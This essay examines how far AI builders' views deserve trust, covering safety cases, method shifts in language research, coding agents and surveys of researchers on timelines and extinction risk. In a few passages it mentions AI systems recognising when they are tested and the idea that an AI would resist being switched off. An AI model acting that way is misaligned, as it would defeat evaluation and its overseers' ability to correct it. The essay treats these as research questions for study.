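A red team can show that a system is unsafe by breaking it, but a failed attack doesn't show that the system is safe. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation therefore use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this idea to AI, saying that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. A high benchmark score can be part of such an argument, but developers must also explain why the system would perform as well in real use, and what would happen if it didn't.

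OpenAI proposed this approach for its own training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which training can't go ahead. They also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

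In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi discusses a plan that includes worst-case stress tests and "pre-mortems", in which staff argue in advance about how a project might fail. He welcomes the plan but worries that it relies on lists of known risks. He doubts that following every item would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The 2018 image defences had a similar problem, because their inventors had tested them against the attacks they knew about.

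Specialists in other safety-critical industries have had more practice with such arguments than AI developers. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, see significant limits in the versions AI alignment researchers have produced. AI developers are still learning which arguments work. Sam Bowman of Anthropic says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that his team started with an approach it had written about and now considers not very workable. The team then argued on other grounds that the risk was very low. Reviewers who wrote their own assessment agreed with that conclusion but disputed some details.

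David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, thinks company culture is a further obstacle. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he describes OpenAI moving from one launch to the next without enough care. He says AI laboratories lack the redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant or a busy airport, where one human error shouldn't be enough to cause a disaster. His job gave him a good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but a less direct view of its competitors.

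No survey seems to have counted how many machine learning researchers have training in security, safety engineering or similar work. Steinhardt's 95% is a guess about how colleagues make predictions, and Field's survey measured familiarity with AI safety ideas, not practice at breaking systems. A job title is therefore poor evidence of this skill. A listener would learn more by asking whether the builder has found serious failures in systems that had passed their tests, and whether that work covered anything like the danger under discussion. Years of attacking image classifiers prepare someone well to judge whether a safeguard will withstand an attacker, but help little in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

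## How quickly does hands-on expertise go out of date?

Practical skill in machine learning, such as rescuing an unstable training run, is specific to a particular method, and the field has changed its main method several times. Researchers often call these changes paradigm shifts because they make much earlier technique obsolete. A builder with fifteen years of experience may have spent most of that time on techniques that few people still use.

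### Five ways to sort film reviews

Sentiment classification is a long-standing task in language processing in which a program decides whether a text such as a film review is favourable. The skill needed to build such a program has changed with each method.

| Main method | How a builder would make the program | Skill that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | List words such as "dull" and "superb", then add rules for phrases such as "not superb" | Knowledge of language |
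| Statistical models, from the 1990s | Choose features, such as pairs of words, and let an algorithm weight them using labelled reviews | Choosing features |
| Deep networks, from the early 2010s | Train a network that finds its own features in labelled reviews | Designing and tuning the network |
| Pretrained language models, from 2018 | Adjust an existing model with labelled reviews or, later, just describe the task to it | Adapting a general model |
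| Reasoning models and agents, from 2024 | Ask an agent to write, test and improve the program | Setting the goal and checking the work |

The older skills kept some value. Someone who understands how negation works can still write a harder test for a modern system, but that knowledge no longer determines whose program wins.

Sometimes the task itself loses importance. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who used to work on sentiment, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the field now concentrates on generating language and that questions researchers once thought central have become peripheral. These changes may also be speeding up. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) tracked how researchers approached various language tasks from 2012 to 2021 and found that they switched approaches more often in later years, especially after pretrained models arrived.

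### What ChatGPT did to language research

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The researchers said that methods change every few years and that each change starts the same cycle. At first, everyone applies the new method to every available task. When the easy gains run out, researchers study its flaws and try alternatives, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. One interviewee joked that they could find their own papers from the easy phase by sorting their publications by citations. A researcher's high citation count may therefore partly reflect good timing in a cycle that has since ended.

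The field has also come to depend more heavily on single methods. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of the archive's papers in a single year. When so many people work with one method, replacing it makes the skills of much of the field less valuable at once.

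Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers for an oral history of how this felt. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on his students' dissertation topics. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that a rival often overtakes a single project, but ChatGPT overtook entire types of research.

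Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen doubts that so much changed. She told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't think anyone has solved language. She also thinks the field has followed one principle since 2013, which is to learn from a large body of text in the hope that this helps with something else. On her account, a researcher who understood that principle in 2013 still understands the basis of today's systems. On the other hand, the interviews by Gururaja and colleagues could understate how much expertise lost its value. They required participants to have at least three publications, and they point out that these participants had succeeded and stayed in the field, so people who left when their skills lost value would be hard to find this way.

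Expertise in language did not help much in spotting the change early. When Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas, found it interesting but conceptually wrong for language. He says he didn't realise a conceptually wrong model could do amazing things with enough data. His student Nazneen Rajani remembers that she and others in the same reading group thought the Transformer looked like a turning point. McCoy's research team dismissed Transformers as a passing fad. Potts later gave GPT-3 logic questions to show his group that it was a "party trick", and after several attempts had to admit it was much more.

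These are memories, and people who guessed right may remember their confidence more clearly than people who guessed wrong. But Mooney, McCoy and Potts gain nothing by recalling their own mistakes. They all knew a lot about language, which may have led them to overestimate how much of that knowledge a system would need.

Sam Bowman, then at New York University, came closer. While checking the results that teams submitted to a benchmark leaderboard, he noticed that more and more of the improvement came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. At the time, people usually assumed that Transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Bowman's advantage was seeing everyone's results side by side, which doesn't require training any of the models.

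### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, had already offered a general explanation for such mistakes. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on what people know about a subject.

His first example is computer chess. Most researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search through moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep networks later used even less of that knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learned from images replaced programs that searched for edges and other shapes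 chosen by researchers.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems because it works at first. A project usually lasts a few years, during which the available computing power changes little, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve the result. Suppose a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every two years. A three-year project then ends with 2.8 times the computing power it began with, but a team working fifteen years after the project began has about 180 times as much. By then, a general method may have overtaken the system built on more expert knowledge.

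The lesson is therefore about expertise as well as algorithms. Experts normally learn from feedback, and in these cases the feedback was accurate, since building in knowledge did improve the chess program or the speech recogniser that year. But researchers learned from it to prefer an approach that would lose over a longer period.

The lesson doesn't apply to every kind of technical knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the field still needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they improve with more computing power. His own career shows that such knowledge can last. In another interview, *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that the Go program AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned by reinforcement. Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The neural-network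 pioneers also saw a neglected skill become valuable again.

### Objections, and Sutton's view of language models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. Image-labelling networks, for example, work well because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also design the training process and assemble the data. When the data lack something that people take for granted, the system can fail badly. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error that people avoid because they know stop signs are red.

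He also objected to the cost and energy use. He wrote that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He feared that training would become too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments, and thought this way of making progress was unsustainable. He was largely right about who could afford training, but the largest companies kept paying for it and progress continued.

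His point about ingenuity has held up better. Researchers stopped programming rules of grammar, but skilled work remained, such as the K2 Team's choice of training text. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) rejects the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", which some readers took from Sutton's essay, and argues that simply gathering more data eventually stops adding variety. People will therefore still need expertise, but a specialist in edge detection may not have the skills the new work requires.

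Sutton is unsure whether language models support his lesson. They use enormous computing power, as the lesson recommends, but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge through their training text. He told Patel that their success with language had surprised him, but he expects them to lose to systems that learn from their own experience. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, however, he said we would have to see whether an opposing approach eventually supersedes them, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

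Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers had always become locked into the human-knowledge approach. Laboratories already add some learning from experience in post-training, but Sutton's main complaint still applies because a model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it.

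Sutton has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. He admitted in the lecture that the field doesn't yet have the reliable continual learning his design requires. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years. Either he is right about language models and many of today's builders are learning skills that will lose much of their value, or the person who identified the pattern has misjudged its next instance.

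### A simple model of decay

A small calculation shows how quickly repeated shifts could add up. If a share $r$ of a skill remains useful after each shift, and shifts come every $k$ years, the share still useful after $t$ years is

$$V(t)=r^{t/k}.$$

If 60% of hands-on expertise survives each shift and shifts come every five years, about 22% ($0.6^3$) remains after fifteen years. The 60% is illustrative, because nobody has measured $r$, and the five-year interval is a rough guess. BERT (2018), ChatGPT (2022) and the first reasoning models (2024) came less than five years apart, but Rogers would count fewer than one shift every five years.

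| Share that survives each shift | Left after 15 years, shift every 3 years | Left after 15 years, shift every 5 years | Left after 15 years, shift every 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 60% | 8% | 22% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 51% | 64% |

The model describes someone who stops learning. Builders who stay in the field keep learning, so the calculation applies more to a famous researcher who has moved into management than to an engineer who trained an AI system last month.

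It also treats all knowledge alike. Probability theory and linear algebra don't expire when a new network design appears. Nor does experimental discipline, such as changing one thing at a time and checking whether a gain is just noise. Julie Kallini, who began a doctorate at Stanford in 2023, told Quanta Magazine that she had dealt with the uncertainty by learning the fundamentals of machine learning well, because it seemed unwise to specialise only in passing trends. If 30% of a researcher's knowledge is durable and the rest decays as before, the share left after fifteen years is

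$$0.3+0.7\times0.6^3\approx 0.45,$$

about twice the earlier figure.

Knowledge of past failures can also last. Someone who remembers why an earlier method stalled may notice when its successor hits the same obstacle. Living through a shift may also help. Callison-Burch said he hadn't predicted ChatGPT but was prepared for it, because he had gone through the same shock with GPT-3. His account is evidence that experience helps people adapt to a change, which is easier than predicting one.

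Evidence is mixed on whether veterans judge the next shift better. Mooney had far more experience than Rajani when they read the Transformer paper. In March 2019, Sutton and Brooks looked back over the same seven decades and drew nearly opposite lessons. If a shift comes every five years, a forty-year career includes perhaps eight, and each is different enough that a researcher can easily learn the wrong thing from the last one.

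### When models write the code

Until recently, hands-on work in machine learning included writing and debugging a lot of code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later figure of more than 90%.

Anthropic is well ahead of most software developers in using AI to write code. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a study of the code-sharing site GitHub that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined in the United States. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic's engineers now direct and review much of the work instead of typing it. One of them had not written a line of code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic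 says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

These figures measure who writes the code, which is only part of research. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that the decisions people still make delay a good deal of work.

Language researchers went through a milder version of this change when they began to share software. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed had once programmed every method themselves. One used to urge students to do the same so that they would understand every detail, but gave up because the methods had become too complicated. Shared software did let new students start producing results within a few weeks instead of six months.

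Shared tools were convenient, but several interviewees remembered bugs or poor documentation in them that had made research results invalid. One widely used evaluation program had an unstated assumption about its input format that massively inflated scores on a well-known dataset. Researchers who had written their own evaluation code would at least have known its assumptions.

AI agents could make such errors more common. Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company's warning that its "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The warning doesn't measure how much skill anyone has lost, but the scale of the agents' work makes the concern plausible. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

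Builders who supervise agents also learn which tasks agents handle well and which results need checking. Nobody has done this for long. Claude Code had been available for only about twenty months by October 2026, so a researcher with 30 years in the field could have little more practice with it than a recent graduate. The longer-serving researcher may still be better at recognising a suspicious result.

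An outsider who uses a released coding agent every day learns much of what an engineer learns by directing the same agent. The engineer still gets access to new models earlier and knows more about how the company trained them. But as writing and debugging code becomes a smaller part of the job, building these systems becomes weaker evidence that someone understands their details.

### Forecasts that cross a shift

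How much this matters depends on how far ahead a builder is looking. Suppose shifts arrive at random, on average once every five years. The chance of at least one within $t$ years is then

$$1-e^{-t/5},$$

which is 18% for one year, 45% for three and 94% for the fourteen years to 2040. The rate is as illustrative as before, but the difference between the first number and the last would survive any reasonable change to it. A builder who predicts next year's model will usually be predicting a product of methods they already use. For 2040, they are almost certainly predicting the results of a method they have never tried.

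Even great skill with the current method doesn't give a builder advance knowledge of the next one. Callison-Burch learned a lot about GPT-3 within days of trying it, but his experience with earlier systems hadn't taught him those things beforehand. Builders can regain expertise quickly once a new system exists, but forecasters have to work without that expertise until then.

The problem affects both optimistic and pessimistic predictions. A prediction that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because their weights stay fixed relies on a limit of the current method, which a later method may not share. A prediction that AI will remain safe because its developers can read its written reasoning also relies on a feature that may disappear. Claims about a weakness that has already persisted through several changes of method, such as Steinhardt's example of altered images, have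 better support.

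## How do different kinds of AI practitioner differ on timelines and risk?

People who build AI systems don't all see the same evidence, so a professor, an engineer at a frontier laboratory and a safety researcher might well expect different futures. Surveys can check this for people who publish research, but they are much less useful for the staff of frontier laboratories, whose opinions reach the public mainly through interviews, resignations and open letters.

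### Four rounds of one survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question about timing is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI counts as feasible whether or not anyone chooses to use the machines, and respondents assume that no major disruption stops scientific work.

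The latest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

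| Round | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks (HLMI) | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, later reported the 2022 round's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2060, a difference too small to matter. Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

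A date in the table isn't the answer of a typical respondent. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through them, the chance that person $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$. They then average the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t).$$

The 50% date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches one half. A date of 2042 could come from 100 people who all expect HLMI in 2042, or from 45 who are sure of 2030, 10 who are sure of 2042 and 45 who are sure of 2090. The real answers vary widely, and the single date doesn't show that disagreement.

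### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents a different question, about when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations were 56 years apart in the 2024 round, and further apart in earlier rounds. They should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

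Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced such different dates. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" didn't bring to mind. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, but respondents would have to expect very severe disruption for that to explain a gap of half a century.

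Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the others how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. In a third method, people estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating that progress gave a median of 19 years.

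Most researchers seem to work out a date when asked rather than have a settled one in mind, so the year 2042 is not very reliable by itself. Changes between survey rounds are better evidence, because any distortion from the wording should be roughly the same each time. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, which suggests that researchers came to expect faster progress. Comparisons between groups also require identically worded questions.

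### From 5% to 10%

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2024 round, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. In 2023, answers to the same question had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

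The median doubled, but concern rose by much less. People tend to answer this kind of question with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have stayed at 5% if a few more had chosen 5%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the version. The mean is higher than the median because 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

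One version of the question asked about a catastrophe caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts gave the versions to different random groups, so no respondent directly contradicted themselves. Naming a specific mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

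The format of the answer may matter even more. In research by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group first read examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, replies that a respondent who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1%. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show which format gives better estimates. The FAQ also concedes that respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind, so a headline that says researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction claims more than their answers support.

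Other surveys define catastrophe differently, so percentages from different surveys can't be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in research, policy and governance, used levels of severity that also cover financial loss and damage to rights and democracy.

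### What researchers worry about most

A survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) seems to give a very different picture. Tech Brew (2025) reports that they polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes an open question in the survey, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

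Someone can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

But the 3% is still hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 10%, because someone who believed there was a one in ten chance of human ruin might be expected to mention it first. AI Impacts' general question has no time limit, so some respondents may have a very distant danger in mind. Others may have given a number only because they were asked for one, without treating it as a reason to act.

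Researchers also disagree about how to respond to the risks. In the 2024 survey round, 34% said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

### The people who did not reply

About nine in ten people invited to the last AI Impacts survey ignored or declined the invitation. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate concern. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), explained that he read the questions and refused to take part because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. His refusal is direct evidence that opinions affect who answers,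 but one case can't show how often this happens.

When Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the 2023 results on a forum, a reader raised the same problem. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered with a rough bound. Suppose a share $s$ of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and researchers with that view are $k$ times as likely to reply as the rest. The true share among everyone invited is then

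$$p=\frac{s}{s+k(1-s)}.$$

With $s=40\%$ and $k=3$, the true share is about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. He thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausibly large for a survey whose invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The same correction would lower the 2024 round's 51% to about 26%, which still leaves a quarter of published researchers with an estimate of 10% or more. A bias this strong would mean that roughly 20% of the worried researchers replied, compared with 7% of the others.

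AI Impacts has some evidence that the real bias was smaller in 2023. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few gave up when they saw questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else, which a campaign by worried people to fill in the survey can't explain.

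The result also weakens the survey as expert testimony, because if people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject give the same median as the whole group, that median probably reflects little special knowledge. The survey is much better evidence that concern is common in the profession than that 5% or 10% is the right estimate.

People who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk can differ far more. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from one by AI Impacts. They weren't a sample of researchers, and they were asked more than two years later, with slightly different wording. But the gap of over 30 points suggests how much self-selection might skew results when nobody tries to limit it.

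### Safety researchers and their colleagues

The largest measured difference is between safety researchers and all other practitioners. Field asked his 111 respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
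| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and perhaps even fewer rated these statements. Every average in their column is a multiple of 1/7, and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry gave ratings. Answers to the first statement had an overall standard deviation of 1.19, so the average of seven people would have a standard error of about $1.19/\sqrt{7}\approx0.45$. The 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is too large to attribute to sampling chance, but the 0.3-point gap between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

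Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was doing this work, so their average may reflect that programme more than safety researchers in general. Still, the most worried group also had the most faith in existing methods (fourth row). Part of the disagreement about risk may therefore be a disagreement about whether today's methods will lead to AGI.

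Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. He tested familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the tables 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, compared with 70% among academics.

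People who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to be sceptical about the risks. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The link may also arise because worried people seek out the safety literature.

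Field's experiment gives some support to this second explanation. Respondents read either a short argument about technological danger or an ordinary news article about AI, then rated the statements again, and their opinions hardly changed. The information they lacked evidently wasn't a simple point that would persuade them immediately, though a few minutes of reading can't replace long study.

The test of familiarity was also fairly narrow. Some 43% of the same respondents had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them presumably apply it every day without using the name. Likewise, someone who had never met the term "instrumental convergence" could still have thought about whether a machine would resist being switched off.

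### Subfield, seniority, region and employer

Subfields are harder to compare because surveys of different communities rarely include the same questions. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language-processing researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Among the 327 with several recent papers in the field, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that serious concern extended beyond safety specialists even then. In 2023, AI Impacts added four broader venues to the two machine learning conferences it had originally surveyed, and researchers from the new venues gave answers similar to those from the original two.

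Surveys of several communities have found doubts about whether current methods are enough.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Language-processing researchers | 17% thought scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field |
| Field, 2025 | Mostly academics | 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI |
| AAAI panel report, 2025 | 475 people, two-thirds of them academics | 76% thought scaling up current approaches unlikely to produce AGI |
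| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough |

The questions differ too much to show a trend. The Cybernews poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, is the most recent but has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample was random. In it, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. These shares add up to 66%, so at least 18% of respondents believed AGI required a fundamental breakthrough but still expected it within five years or thought it was already here.

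Seniority has made little difference to timelines where researchers have measured it. In the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, neither a researcher's experience nor their citation count predicted when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is consistent with veterans' mixed record in judging changes of method. However, the result is ten years old, and the survey covered published authors, not the senior staff who run large training projects.

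In the same round, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, compared with 74 for those whose first degree was from North America. The Asian group also gave earlier dates in 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 its median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was higher. These researchers were somewhat less likely than average to answer the survey, so full participation would probably have made the overall timelines slightly shorter and the risk estimates slightly higher. Nobody has explained the regional difference. Experience building AI systems is an unlikely cause, since both groups publish at the same conferences and use much the same methods.

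Among people who answer surveys, forecasts differ less by employer than public arguments between companies and professors suggest. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median risk of at least 5% in the 2023 round. The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists on its standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Individual panelists disagreed much more. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

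The Institute described several possible states of AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later say that each one matched reality best. The answers do not show how likely panelists thought each scenario was. The average for rapid progress was 23%, which would result if every panelist was certain it would not happen but expected 23% of colleagues to think it had. The same average would result if every panelist gave it a 23% chance and expected the whole panel to recognise it if it happened. After criticism from readers, the Institute changed its report to match the question it had asked, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

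Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to guess what percentage of others would agree with the statement about scaling. The average guess was 47%, but only 17% agreed. Asking panelists what others will say may therefore add an error that a direct question would avoid.

### What surveys miss at the frontier laboratories

AI Impacts warns that its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier laboratories, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences it recruits from. Even the interviews by Field and colleagues included only seven frontier-lab researchers.

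Including more frontier staff might not change the headline date much. Suppose they made up a tenth of the sample and were all certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030. The combined curve would then reach 50% when the other respondents' curve reached 44%. In the 2023 round, the curve rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two points a year, so the headline date would be roughly three years earlier. An average over thousands of respondents can therefore look much the same whether or not a small group of insiders strongly disagrees with it, so finding out what insiders think requires surveying them separately.

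No public survey seems to have compared different kinds of AI practitioner using a proper sample, so the available evidence is statements by individuals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates have different time limits and conditions, so an average would be meaningless. They are also public only because these three people spoke out, and a colleague who thinks the risk is negligible has less reason to give an estimate.

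A larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), including John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Pachocki. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the American government to support tools for slowing it. The number of signatures shows that concern within these companies extends beyond a few eccentrics. The share of employees who agree is unknown, because nobody counted those who read the statement and declined to sign. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to a probability or a date.

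Alarm has grown since then among people who specialise in AI safety. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quoted Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board and speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that some evidence, taken at face value, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year. The article notes that the two are married, that their circle is small, and that most people in it still expect such dangers in a few years, not a few months.

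## How do selection and incentives shape what builders believe and say?

The builders the public hears from chose to work in AI, and the frontier staff among them also chose to join a company, stay there and speak publicly. If their opinions about AI influenced any of those choices, those opinions also affected which builders the public hears from, a distortion called a selection effect. Money and status can also change what builders say, and perhaps what they believe.

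### Who goes into AI

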